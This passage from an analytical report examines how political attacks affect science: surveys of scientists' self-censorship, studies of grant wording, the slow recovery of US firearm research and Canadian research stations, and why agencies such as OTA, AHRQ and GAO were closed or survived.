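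Of the scientists contacted, 6.7% responded, a smaller share than in earlier years. Officials had told some staff at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service not to take part. The low response rate makes trends hard to interpret. The share of EPA respondents who said they could not openly express concerns without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. But the number who said so fell from 382 to 191, because far fewer people answered the question (about 430, down from about 1,600). Fear may have spread, or less worried colleagues may have stopped answering.

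Differences between agencies are more convincing evidence. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the share of respondents reporting fear fell from 36% in 2006 to 22% in 2018, and several scientists praised their commissioner. If they had simply been expressing dislike of President Trump, the FDA's results should have looked more like the EPA's.

The Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed scientists at six agencies again under President Biden for *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023). More than a third said political interests hindered science-based decisions at their agency, down from half in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023). The improvement is plausible, though scientists who sympathize with the group may also have rated their agencies more generously under a president they preferred.

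### The newest surveys

Since 2025, researchers have surveyed university scientists about federal and state policies. For *Self-censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, Welch and Johnson asked 280 scientists at 131 universities what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. The scientists belong to SciOPS, a survey panel run from Arizona State University. Almost half had reframed research topics, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic. About 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public.

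SciOPS also reported that 55% had edited keywords in research proposals. Welch and Johnson described the same group as having "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, which could include people who checked their wording without changing it.

The share of scientists who edited words is close to that in Kempner's survey, but the share who abandoned topics is about twice as high, even though critics had singled out everyone in Kempner's survey by name. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. The government also canceled thousands of grants in 2025, so scientists had more reason to expect that a sensitive topic would cost them money.

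*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), from the higher education research nonprofit Ithaka S+R, describes a much larger survey from autumn 2025. Of all respondents, 20% had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. The share was 29% in the 21 states that restrict teaching about "divisive concepts", such as some ideas about race and gender. These laws mainly limit teaching, so avoiding research because of them is close to a textbook chilling effect. By comparison, 8% of all respondents had lost a federal grant in 2025.

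Some respondents in other states must have reported avoiding topics too. If half of all respondents worked in the 21 restrictive states, about 11% of the rest must have reported doing so for the overall figure to reach 20%. They may have feared that their own state would pass a similar law, or used the question to express more general unhappiness.

Only about 3% of the people Ithaka S+R contacted responded. Applying the calculation from Kempner's study to all three surveys shows that a larger survey does not solve non-response.

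| Survey | People contacted | Responses analyzed | Result among respondents | Possible share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 162 | 82 | 51% removed sensitive words | 26% to 75% |
| PIPSC | 15,398 | 4,069 | 86% feared reprisal for sharing concerns | 23% to 96% |
| Ithaka S+R | 225,663 | 4,003 | 20% avoided topics because of state laws or policies | 0.4% to 99% |

The last range is too wide because the mailing list included administrators who may do no research. Even so, Kempner's 82 answers leave a much narrower range than Ithaka S+R's 4,003.

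Non-response can also bias results in either direction. In a 2025 survey of ecologists, only 2% of respondents welcomed the administration's changes. The Wildlife Society, an association of wildlife biologists, warned that the survey may have attracted the people hurt most by federal policies, while government employees and immigrants may have stayed silent out of fear.

### The wording of grants

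Researchers can use public grant databases to study scientists' wording without surveying them, which avoids faulty memory and non-response. In an early count, National Public Radio found that use of "climate change" in the titles and summaries of National Science Foundation grants fell by 40% between 2016 and 2017, according to Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves*. Such a count cannot show whether the foundation funded less climate research or scientists described it differently.

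Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed the same NIH projects from one year to the next. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. The team identified 5,461 continuing grants whose fiscal 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 sensitive terms. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of these terms. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 such summaries had lost all their sensitive terms.

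The edits also changed official statistics, because NIH uses software to sort grants into spending categories based on their text. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although the edited projects kept their funding. NIH's published total for the category fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. Among the grants the team could trace, projects that left the category after such an edit accounted for $125 million of a $554 million net fall, so not all of the decline was lost research.

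It is less clear whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a group and found that 49 had changed their stated aims as well as their wording. But clinical trial records showed much less change. Researchers registered new trials involving the group for 6.4% of projects whose summaries had dropped its name and 6.2% of those whose summaries were unchanged. The records covered less than two years, which is short for medical research.

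This is the best study of grant wording, but it does not isolate self-censorship, because NIH had asked for these edits before it would release money and the database does not show who made them. Word counts also become less reliable when scientists try to avoid attention. Kempner had noted that once researchers removed sensitive words from their grants, nobody could use a keyword search to tell whether funding for sexuality research had fallen.

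### Comparing output with an unaffected group

Another method, called difference-in-differences, compares scientists exposed to a threat with similar scientists who were not. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group:

**Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)**

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in the year before politicians attack it and 104 in the year after. A similar field that nobody attacked goes from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of the attack is (104 − 100) − (120 − 100), or −16. The attacked field's output grew, but it published 16 fewer papers than it would have if it had grown by as many papers as the other field.

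The answer is correct only if both fields would otherwise have grown equally. If the attacked field had already been slowing down and would have added only 10 papers, the real loss is 6. If fear also spread to the comparison field, the method underestimates the damage. One of the studies of firearm research used a similar method, with papers on other causes of death among young people as the comparison.

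Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, applied the method to economics, where researchers often post working papers long before a journal publishes them. Their data included 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They searched the abstracts for 197 terms that US agencies had reportedly flagged in early 2025, and used a language model to exclude irrelevant uses, such as "equity" meaning company shares. They then compared US universities that depended more on federal research money with those that depended on it less.

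They estimated the effect with a regression, which in simplified form is:

**Y = a + b × After + c × Exposed + β × (After × Exposed) + controls**

Y is 1 if a paper's abstract uses a flagged term in connection with gender, race or the environment, and 0 otherwise. "After" is 1 for papers from 2025 onward, and "Exposed" is 1 for papers whose authors are mostly at the more dependent universities. β is the difference-in-differences.

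The share of papers using these terms fell by an estimated 2.7 percentage points relative to the less dependent universities. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 40 tries. The fall is substantial, since only about 11% of all the papers used such terms. A simple count would not have shown the fall, because more papers used them in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years.

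Self-censorship explains the result better than lost grants do. Only 6.5% of the US papers acknowledged money from the National Science Foundation, and the result held when the economists excluded papers that mentioned any federal agency. No federal rule covered the wording of working papers. But university administrators may have encouraged caution, and the economists could not fully separate that influence from the authors' own fear.

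The finding is also somewhat fragile. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of their team's, the fall was only 1.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. About half of the main estimate came from papers whose central question concerned gender, race or the environment, which may reflect a change in topics, but that half was not statistically significant by itself. In environmental research, flagged words became less common while the share of papers on the subject barely changed. Total output did not clearly fall at the more dependent universities. The study is fairly good evidence that economists changed their wording and weaker evidence that they changed their topics.

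### Why fear, wording and lost research differ

These measures are not interchangeable. A scientist may be frightened and change nothing, or may delete a word without any fear because a project officer suggested it. A reworded study may go ahead exactly as planned. Dropping a study doesn't always harm science, because someone else may do it or the researcher may find a better question.

Kempner's survey shows how much these measures can differ. Of the 82 respondents, some 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 54% felt nervous or fearful. About 51% removed words, 17% dropped studies, and 5% changed careers. A critic could minimize the damage by citing only the 5% who changed careers, while an advocate could cite only the 71% who saw a chilling effect.

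Research that nobody began is the hardest to count. One of Kempner's interviewees had set aside a proposal that NIH had already reviewed, so there was a document to show for it. A scientist who decides an idea is too risky before writing a proposal leaves no record, and neither does a student who chooses a safer field. Kempner's survey could not have included that student, because everyone in it had already won an NIH grant. Formal complaints are also an incomplete record. In the 2018 survey of federal scientists, only 42% said they would be willing to report a violation of scientific integrity and trusted that they would be treated fairly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

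Any estimate of missing research depends on a guess about what scientists would have done without the threat of retaliation. Scientists were not completely candid before that threat. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023), Clark, Jussim and colleagues reported that nearly all US scientists censor their empirical beliefs to some extent, and argued that the pressure often comes from colleagues rather than governments. Without a survey baseline from before a political attack, researchers may wrongly attribute some of this earlier self-censorship to politicians.

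### Scientists who became more determined

Attacks also encourage some scientists. About 10% of Kempner's respondents felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a "badge of honor" and a reason to finish their research. But these researchers also edited their proposals as a precaution.

It is hard to predict who will react this way. Kempner found no obvious difference by tenure, seniority, gender or discipline, though the sample was small. Rohner and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior economists or between men and women. Senior researchers have more job security than junior ones but may also have laboratories to protect.

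Some government scientists spoke out in 2025 despite the risk. At least two agencies put staff on leave after they criticized the administration's research cuts, and some later lost their jobs, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*. Many others kept talking to reporters anonymously.

Paper counts can also understate the losses if some determined scientists respond to an attack by writing more. If ten researchers each abandon a paper and four others each write an extra one, the total falls by only six. The four extra papers may not address any of the ten abandoned questions.

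## How research programs recover after cuts

Studies that scientists abandon under threat do not resume when the threat ends. A damaged program first needs permission to work, then money, then people able to do the work, then usable data before it can produce results. A legislature can grant permission and money with a vote, but the rest takes years, and some of it never comes back. US firearm research shows this sequence most clearly because Congress granted permission and money almost two years apart.

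### Permission in 2018, money for fiscal 2020

In March 2018 Congress used a spending bill to clarify that the CDC could study gun violence, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Alex Azar, the health secretary, had just testified that the Dickey Amendment did not impede research and was "simply about advocacy". The CDC had told a senator much the same in 2016. The clarification therefore changed the law very little, and it included no funding.

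The money followed 21 months later, after Democrats had won the House. KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s* described a December 2019 deal that provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, split evenly between NIH and the CDC. The agencies then had to invite and review proposals, and most of the first grants were made in September 2020, according to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence. Giffords, a gun-control group, reported that the CDC's first round paid for 16 projects lasting two to three years. Four dealt with firearm suicide, which the Justice Department's research had largely neglected.

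Lin and colleagues added up the grants and publications of five federal agencies for the first three years of renewed funding.

| Agency | Firearm research grants per year, 2020–2022 | Publications per year |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $33.5 million | 41.3 |
| CDC | $16.3 million | 13.0 |
| National Institute of Justice | $2.1 million | 7.3 |
| National Science Foundation | $1.0 million | 2.5 |
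| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | $0.8 million | 1.0 |

The total is about $53.7 million a year. Stark and Shah had found only $22 million in total from 2004 to 2015, though they counted differently. NIH awarded far more than the $12.5 million a year that Congress had reserved for it, so much of its firearm money probably came from its general budget. NIH could therefore legally keep funding some of this work even if Congress removed the reserved amount, though its managers might not dare to, given what the CDC's managers did after 1996.

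Publications rose too. Papers that acknowledged a federal health agency went from between eight and nine a year in 1997–2013 to about 26 a year in 2014–2019, before Congress provided any money, and then to 63 a year in 2020–2022. The timing of the new appropriation doesn't fit the later rise very well. A two-year project that began in September 2020 would have finished in September 2022, and its main paper would usually have appeared later still. Most of the papers from 2020 and 2021 must have come from older grants or from researchers already working on guns. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which gave researchers another reason to study them.

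The same mismatch undermines Lin and colleagues' comparison of agencies. They divided each agency's grants by its publications and suggested the result might help measure efficiency. The CDC spent about $1.25 million per paper and the National Institute of Justice about $280,000. Part of the gap may reflect the cost of experiments, as they argued, but the CDC was also paying for studies that hadn't had time to produce a paper.

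### People and data

Money could not immediately replace the researchers who had never entered the field. ABC News, in coverage that KFF Health News collected, reported that young scientists had stayed away because they expected a constant struggle for funding. A student who chose another subject in 2002 would have been mid-career by 2020. Universities can train new people, but experienced researchers must supervise them.

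The data were in worse condition. For *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (2025), Million, Bossaller and Gidakovic interviewed nine people connected to a research network at the University of Michigan and six criminologists from outside it, who together mentioned 43 data sources. During the years without much federal money, universities, state agencies, a surgeons' association, the nonprofit Gun Violence Archive and others had paid for data collection where they could, but they used different definitions and covered different places.

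A researcher studying why people get shot may need a victim's medical history from a hospital, the circumstances from the police and neighborhood details from another source. One interviewee had spent years trying to get gun violence data from one state, while Colorado employed a data scientist who had already linked injuries to criminal histories and food aid records.

New grants did not fix this, because most of them pay researchers to answer a particular question rather than to merge other people's records. The Michigan network now requires its six NIH-funded projects to collect data with a shared codebook, which will make their results comparable. But researchers can't now record the nonfatal shootings that hospitals and police missed in 2005.

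The funding gap is only part of the explanation. Million and colleagues also heard about privacy law, slow responses to records requests and wounded people who never sought medical care, all of which would have caused problems without the gap. They noted that criminologists, who relied mostly on crime data, had not faced the same problems during the gap as public health researchers. This suggests that the missing money mattered, but the evidence is thin because the interviews were meant to help the network serve its users and did not use a formal sample.

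### Layoffs while the money continued

In 2025 the revived program kept its appropriation but lost many of the people who ran it. In April the administration cut 89 of the 180 positions in the CDC's violence prevention division, according to The Spokesman-Review. The University of Michigan, summarizing reporting by The Trace, put the loss at about three-quarters of the division's staff. It also reported that dozens of people had lost their jobs in the unit that runs WISQARS, the CDC's public database of injuries and deaths.

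A second round of layoffs came in October. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reported that the injury center had about 250 people left, down from roughly 700 at the start of the year. The center lost the science office that checked and published its work, and an operations team whose loss put its reporting system for violent deaths in doubt. The staff numbers came from one anonymous source, in a week when the government was already withdrawing many of the layoff notices. In November, the stopgap law that ended the government shutdown reversed layoffs made during the shutdown, so 250 was probably a low point.

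The CDC as a whole had lost about a quarter of its employees that year, while its injury center had lost nearly two-thirds, according to Axios. The health department said it was ending wasteful and duplicative work, but a general wish to shrink the agency does not explain why the injury center lost so much more. The Spokesman-Review wrote that the violence prevention division had been under close scrutiny because of its firearm research. That makes retaliation plausible, though no official has publicly confirmed it.

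The layoffs came just as the CDC's grants were producing results. One CDC-funded project examined an anonymous tip line in North Carolina schools from 2019 to 2023. It credited the tips with more than 1,000 mental health interventions, the prevention of 38 acts of school violence, and more than 100 lives saved from imminent suicide. Nobody can be sure how many of those students would otherwise have died. Universities do most of this research, so it can survive layoffs at the CDC for a while. The national data on violent deaths are more vulnerable because CDC staff run the system, and any year they fail to record properly will leave a permanent gap in the data.

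### Three attempts to end the funding

House appropriators have tried to remove the money three years in a row. Their committee's bill for fiscal 2025 would have ended firearm research funding at both agencies, according to the American Public Health Association's press release *House Appropriations Bill Would Eliminate Funding for Crucial Firearm Injury and Mortality*. For fiscal 2026, the White House and the House both proposed no money for the CDC's program. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows that the final law kept $12.5 million for each agency. Senators had added an instruction that CDC awards should support "ideologically and politically unbiased research projects".

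The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027, approved in June 2026, would again end the funding at both agencies. The committee's reason, as quoted by COSSA, was the CDC's "historic avoidance" of research into crimes and deaths prevented by defensive gun use. The scientific complaint is fair, since estimates of defensive gun use vary enormously, but it is a poor reason to end the funding, because a program with no money will not study the subject. The committee could have reserved some of the $12.5 million for it instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on November 16, and Congress has not settled the final law.

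The CDC (2026) was still planning new grants in July 2026, when it published a forecast of 12 awards of up to $650,000 each for research on preventing gun injuries "without infringing on the rights of legal firearm owners". Dickey had used nearly the same argument to defend the research in 2015, but a cautious applicant might still take the phrase as a hint about which findings would be welcome.

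The appropriation has stayed at $25 million since fiscal 2020, while prices have risen by roughly a quarter, so it now buys about a fifth less research. States have filled a little of the gap. The New Jersey Gun Violence Research Center's *Jan 2026. Trace Article* (2026) reported that the center had raised its grants from around $700,000 a year to $1.1 million. That increase is less than the maximum for one of the CDC's planned awards. The center had also received far more applications than usual, which its director attributed largely to the disappearance of new federal opportunities.

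### Canada's lakes and its polar laboratory

The Experimental Lakes Area lost less time than American firearm research did. An agreement on May 10, 2013, let scientists return less than six weeks after the federal money ran out and before most of the summer's fieldwork, so they could resume existing experiments, including the long-running study of algae in Lake 227. But The Narwhal's *Federal Science Cuts Stall Climate, Mercury Research* (2014) and the outlet's earlier coverage show that the agreement allowed no new projects that year, so the nanosilver study had to wait.

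The new operator, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, already had to raise money for its core work, and its president called finding another $2 million a year for the station "a big challenge". Ontario and Manitoba helped, and the federal government began contributing again in 2016, after Harper lost power.

The transfer also meant that the station's scientists, as employees of the institute, no longer needed a federal minister's approval to talk to a reporter. Diane Orihel, a doctoral student who led the campaign to save the station, said she was delighted that it would be "freed from the shackles" of the federal government. The scientists still depended on politicians for money, and a province can have industries it does not want to upset. Funding from more than one government gives some protection, because no single government can close the station as easily as the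 fisheries department did.

Reopening the station did not bring everyone back. Britt Hall, a biogeochemist at the University of Regina, had worked there on a seven-year experiment that added mercury to a lake, a forest and a wetland. When the station closed, the team was measuring how long the mercury took to leave the fish. The station had reopened by May 2014, but Hall had lost a separate federal grant after Ottawa shifted research money toward projects with industrial partners. Three industries that release mercury turned down requests for support. Hall's group had shrunk from about five students to one, and it was uncertain whether Hall could afford to return to the lakes.

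The Polar Environment Atmospheric Research Laboratory at Eureka, in the high Arctic, regained only part of its funding after a cut. It needed about $1.5 million a year. It lost its main source of money when Harper's government stopped funding a climate science foundation, and it had to close for part of 2012. A little over a year later, the government offered $1 million a year for five years. Thomas Duck, a climate scientist at Dalhousie University, put the restored funding at 40% below the original amount.

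Duck's team fell much further, from ten people to one graduate student. The laboratory had laid off all the operators who knew how to keep its 25 instruments running in Arctic conditions. A $1.2 million laser radar the team had helped build was switched off. Older graduate students had always trained the younger ones, and a two-year break ended that. Duck had been studying how the atmosphere affects permafrost, the frozen ground under northern roads and buildings, but said the team could no longer make a credible case for a grant to continue. This is one scientist's account, given soon after the loss, but it is convincing on the main point because he described such specific damage, with a cut of about a third leaving him a tenth of his team.

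### What changed after the 2015 election

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the election in October 2015 and told federal scientists within weeks that they could speak about their work. Permission to speak was again the quickest thing to restore. Nikiforuk (2017), a journalist and severe critic of Harper, wrote that by February 2017 open censorship had largely ended, except in the parks service, but that the new government had not brought back many of the lost jobs and programs. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for either.

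In the 2017 union survey, just over half of respondents still felt unable to speak freely, which also suggests that an announcement helped but was not enough. Secrecy persisted in places, and the fisheries department kept withholding its 2012 report on a salmon virus for years after the election.

Some of the pessimism of 2017 was premature. David Schindler, the lakes station's founder, doubted that Canada would ever restore the fish habitat protections that Harper had weakened in 2012, but Parliament did so in 2019. Jobs are less secure, because the freedom to talk to reporters does not protect a laboratory from government-wide staff cuts. The federal budget of November 2025, under a Liberal government with no quarrel with scientists in general, planned to reduce the public service by about 40,000 positions from its peak.

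### How long the delay lasts

For firearm research, the delay between funding and results was probably three to five years. The first grants took nine months to arrive, the projects lasted two or three years, and writing and reviewing a paper often takes another year. The delay is almost two years longer if counted from the 2018 clarification.

The Canadian estimates are much weaker.

| Program | Money stopped | Money returned | Estimated delay before results | Basis for the estimate |
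|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firearm research | 1996, with a further fall after 1999 | Fiscal 2020 | 3 to 5 years | Grant dates and planned project lengths |
| Experimental Lakes Area | March 2013 | April 2014 | Little for existing experiments; at least 3 or 4 years for new ones | Length of a typical lake experiment |
| Polar laboratory | Early 2012 | 2013, at a lower level | Unknown; permafrost work had not resumed by May 2014 | One scientist's account |

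The figure for new lake experiments is based on one season to record a lake's normal condition, one or two to alter it, and at least one more to study the effects and publish. Some experiments would take far longer, as the eight-year acid experiment did.

Other agencies recovered at a similar pace. The Chemical Safety Board took nearly three years to clear its backlog, and the Agriculture Department's relocated research service took about two years to regain most of its staff numbers. None of these cases had a comparison group, and they include only programs that survived in some form, so they probably make recovery look easier than it is.

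The lag also delays evidence of new damage. Most papers published in 2026 come from grants awarded several years earlier, so the number of firearm studies could keep rising even if the 2025 layoffs seriously harmed the field. If the lag is the same as before, the losses will not show in journals until about 2028.

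## Why some bodies are closed and others survive

The quality of a research body's work does little to explain whether it survived an attack on its funding. It mattered more whether the attackers needed the consent of someone who disagreed with them. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House tried to stop funding the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which advised doctors, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Only the Office of Technology Assessment closed. In 2025 House Republicans tried to halve the budget of Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, and failed.

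### The health research agency and the back surgeons

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. A team it funded reviewed the research on low-back pain and found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. The team also found that complications were common. In a guideline published in December 1994, the agency told doctors that most uncomplicated back pain did not require surgery.

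The finding threatened spinal fusion, a profitable operation. *Hope or Hype*, a set of slides by the back-pain researcher Deyo, reports that the screws used in many fusions added about $13,000 to the price, and that a surgical device maker sought an injunction to block the guideline. The North American Spine Society, a surgeons' association, attacked the review's methods and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. Neil Kahanovitz, a Virginia back surgeon, founded a group to lobby against the agency and won over several House Republicans. One of them, Henry Bonilla, had a patient of Kahanovitz's on his staff and also led the fight against OSHA's ergonomics rules. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints this account from a history of the agency in the journal *Health Affairs*.

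The House's spending bill for fiscal 1996 gave the agency no money. Medical societies lobbied the Senate, which restored funding, but the agency's budget still fell from about $163 million to $125 million. In June 1996 a House subcommittee cut another $19 million and put it back the same day. In *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding*, the agency's head, Gaus (1996), wrote that the reversal followed broad support from the health care industry.

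In 1996 the agency also stopped producing guidelines, the work that had caused the trouble, and a 1999 law removed its duty to support them. The same law renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy". Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine, credited the turnaround to support from health insurers and other industry groups.

The back-pain finding was probably one cause of the attempt to close the agency. The surgeons cited it when they asked Congress to end the funding, which is strong evidence. But many House Republicans already distrusted the agency because they associated it with President Clinton's failed health plan. The proposed cut was also far larger than the guidelines program. *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar 1995), testimony from Congress's auditors, put spending on guidelines at about $6 million a year. It reported that users praised the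 agency's methods but found its guidelines long and confusing, and that more than 75 organizations already published their own. These were good reasons to change the program but not to close the agency.

The back-pain dispute was more dangerous to the agency than an earlier one over cataract surgery. In 1993 eye surgeons attacked a cataract study the agency had funded, but they never went after the agency's budget. They dropped the matter when the data helped them rebut a claim that surgeons were doing too many cataract operations. The back-pain review gave back surgeons no such help, and by 1995 they had a House majority willing to listen to them.

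### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get scientific advice without having to rely on the executive branch. OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers, which laid out options without recommending one. In 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and around 200 staff.

The best-known unwelcome finding of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A 1984 OTA study cast doubt on whether the system would work as promised. In a paper, the conservative Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan but praised OTA's independence and quality controls. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

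The missile study is a poor explanation for OTA's closure. OTA closed eleven years after the study, and its funding kept growing for most of that time. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the 1995 bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said other agencies could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had raised very similar objections about duplication when legislators first proposed the office.

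Republicans probably closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly for symbolic reasons. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress. One Republican told the House, according to the Congressional Record, that they were "cutting our own spending first". The bill cut spending on Congress by $207 million, and closing OTA accounted for roughly a tenth of that. Republicans would probably have closed OTA even if it had endorsed missile defense, so the closure does not count as retaliation. OTA's reputation for bias may still have made it an easier choice than Congress's other research offices.

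OTA had defenders in both parties, but they could not save even part of it. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving most of its analysts and $15 million to the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* says the House rejected this amendment, while a Senate committee report from the time says the House adopted it. The committee opposed the transfer because it thought the move would harm the research service. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to shut down, and its funding ended in February 1996.

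Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office just by appropriating money. The House tried to do this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final law left the money out. The promised substitutes for OTA arrived slowly. The Government Accountability Office published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019.

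### The Government Accountability Office

GAO audits federal programs and also rules on whether the executive has illegally withheld money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president hold back appropriated funds only in limited circumstances and after notifying Congress. GAO can sue to have the money released. In May 2025 it ruled that the Transportation Department had broken the act by withholding money for electric vehicle chargers.

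A month later, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget for fiscal 2026 by 49%, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million. Their bill also barred GAO from suing over withheld funds unless both chambers first passed a resolution allowing it. Democrats called the cut political retribution, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

The bill supports the Democrats' accusation. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows that the bill would have cut total spending by $282 million, less than the $396 million it would have cut from GAO. The other bodies in the bill would therefore have gained money overall, so general austerity cannot explain the cut to GAO. The clause about lawsuits dealt with the very power that GAO might have used against the administration. Some legislators may also have disliked GAO's freedom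 to start investigations that nobody in Congress had requested, but the committee voted down an amendment that would have required GAO to give notice before doing so.

The House Appropriations Committee's official summary, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), said only that the bill cut funding "in a responsible fiscal manner". The proposal was probably retaliation, although its timing is weak evidence because it came in an ordinary budget round. It is hard to imagine the same members proposing to halve GAO's budget and restrict its lawsuits if GAO had ruled for the president.

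The Senate committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill that kept GAO's budget level. The law that passed in November 2025 also kept it level and left out the clause on lawsuits. The House committee tried again for fiscal 2027, approving $611.9 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Its bill also restored the clause. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary* predicted more than 1,000 layoffs.

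A president can propose giving the Chemical Safety Board no money, but can't do the same to GAO. GAO is part of Congress, and by law the president must include the budget requests of Congress's agencies in the White House budget without changing them.

### The health agency's second crisis

GAO has continued to issue unwelcome rulings, including one about AHRQ, the agency that had survived the back surgeons' campaign against it. In October 2026, GAO's decision *Department of Health and Human Services* found that the health department had illegally withheld AHRQ's grant money for fiscal 2025 after laying off the staff who managed the grants. GAO reasoned that the department could choose which research to fund but could not decline to spend the money.

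By then AHRQ had almost stopped working. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) reported that Congress had given the agency $345 million for fiscal 2026, but that by late July it had spent less than $15 million on grants. It had issued no new grant in over a year, and about 75% of its staff had left or lost their jobs. That month it told researchers it was halting at least 104 grants, many of them on patient safety.

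No particular finding seems to have prompted the push to close the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The agency had avoided controversy since the 1990s, and its work on medical errors had supporters in both parties. House Republicans had wanted to close it for years, arguing that its work was duplicative. Roll Call's *Eliminating Health Agency May Take Financial Toll* (2015) reported that three consecutive subcommittee chairs had supported closing it. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $240 million for AHRQ and the House committee proposed no funding, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

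In 1995 the agency's opponents needed a new law, and the Senate would not agree to one. In 2025 the administration could dismiss the staff without new legislation. AHRQ's defenders won the appropriation but could not make the department spend it.

### What political scientists know about closure

Political scientists once thought that governments almost never closed agencies. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared lists of federal organizations from 1923 and 1973 and found that 148 of the 175 on the first list, or 85%, still existed. His comparison left out every organization created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

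In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the year each one began, and found that 62% had closed by the end of the period. Even a low yearly risk can add up to a share that large. With a constant 3% chance of closure each year, about 60% of agencies would be gone after 30 years. The count also depends on the definition of closure, since a merger can end an agency while its staff carry on with the same work.

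Lewis then estimated that an agency's yearly risk of being closed rose when power passed to opponents of the politicians who had created it. In a 2003 book on agency design, Lewis also found that agencies lasted longer if their legal form insulated them from the president, for example as commissions whose members serve fixed terms. Such protections may be weaker since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

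These studies did not record what the agencies had published, so they cannot show how often a finding led to a closure. If new majorities often close their opponents' agencies anyway, a closure soon after an election is weak evidence of retaliation, even if the agency had just published an unwelcome finding.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out NASA's canceled aircraft project, where no finding was in dispute, and two draft reports that were threatened only by House proposals. A dash means none is known or the evidence is too weak to name one.

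| Case | Lever | Trigger | Organized opponents | Organized defenders | Legal basis | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCPR, 1995 | Zeroing out | Back-pain findings | Spine surgeons | Medical societies, insurers | Statute | Private guidelines | Cut by a quarter; guidelines ended |
| OTA, 1995 | Zeroing out | — | Conservative critics | — | Statute, still in force | GAO, years later | Closed |
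| GAO, 2025 | Proposed cut and rider | Rulings on withheld funds | — | — | Statute; belongs to Congress | — | Budget unchanged |
| AHRQ, 2025 | Layoffs, withheld grants | — | — | Health researchers | Statute and appropriation | — | Barely working |
| CDC gun research, 1996 | Rider and cut | Study of guns in homes | National Rifle Association | — | General research powers | Justice Department, foundations | Nearly ended; revived in 2020 |
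| CDC injury center, 2025 | Layoffs | Possibly gun research | — | Public health groups | Appropriation | States, slightly | Funded, but most staff gone |
| Gun-trace records, 2003 | Rider | Use in lawsuits | Gun-rights groups, police union | Cities | Public records law | — | Still restricted |
| Ergonomics, 1990s | Riders | Planned regulation | Business groups | Unions | Regulator's general powers | Separate research agency | Rule revoked; research continued |
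| NIH sexuality grants, 2003 | Failed amendment, list of grants | Research topics | Religious lobby | — | General research powers | — | Grants kept; wording changed |
| Political science, 2013 | Rider | — | — | Scholars | General research powers | — | Rider lapsed within a year |
| Chemical Safety Board, since 2017 | Requests for zero | — | — | Chemical industry, safety engineers | Clean Air Act | Regulators, partly | Funded; seats empty |
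| Labor statistics chief, 2025 | Dismissal | Weak jobs report | — | Economists | Removable at will | — | Data continued |
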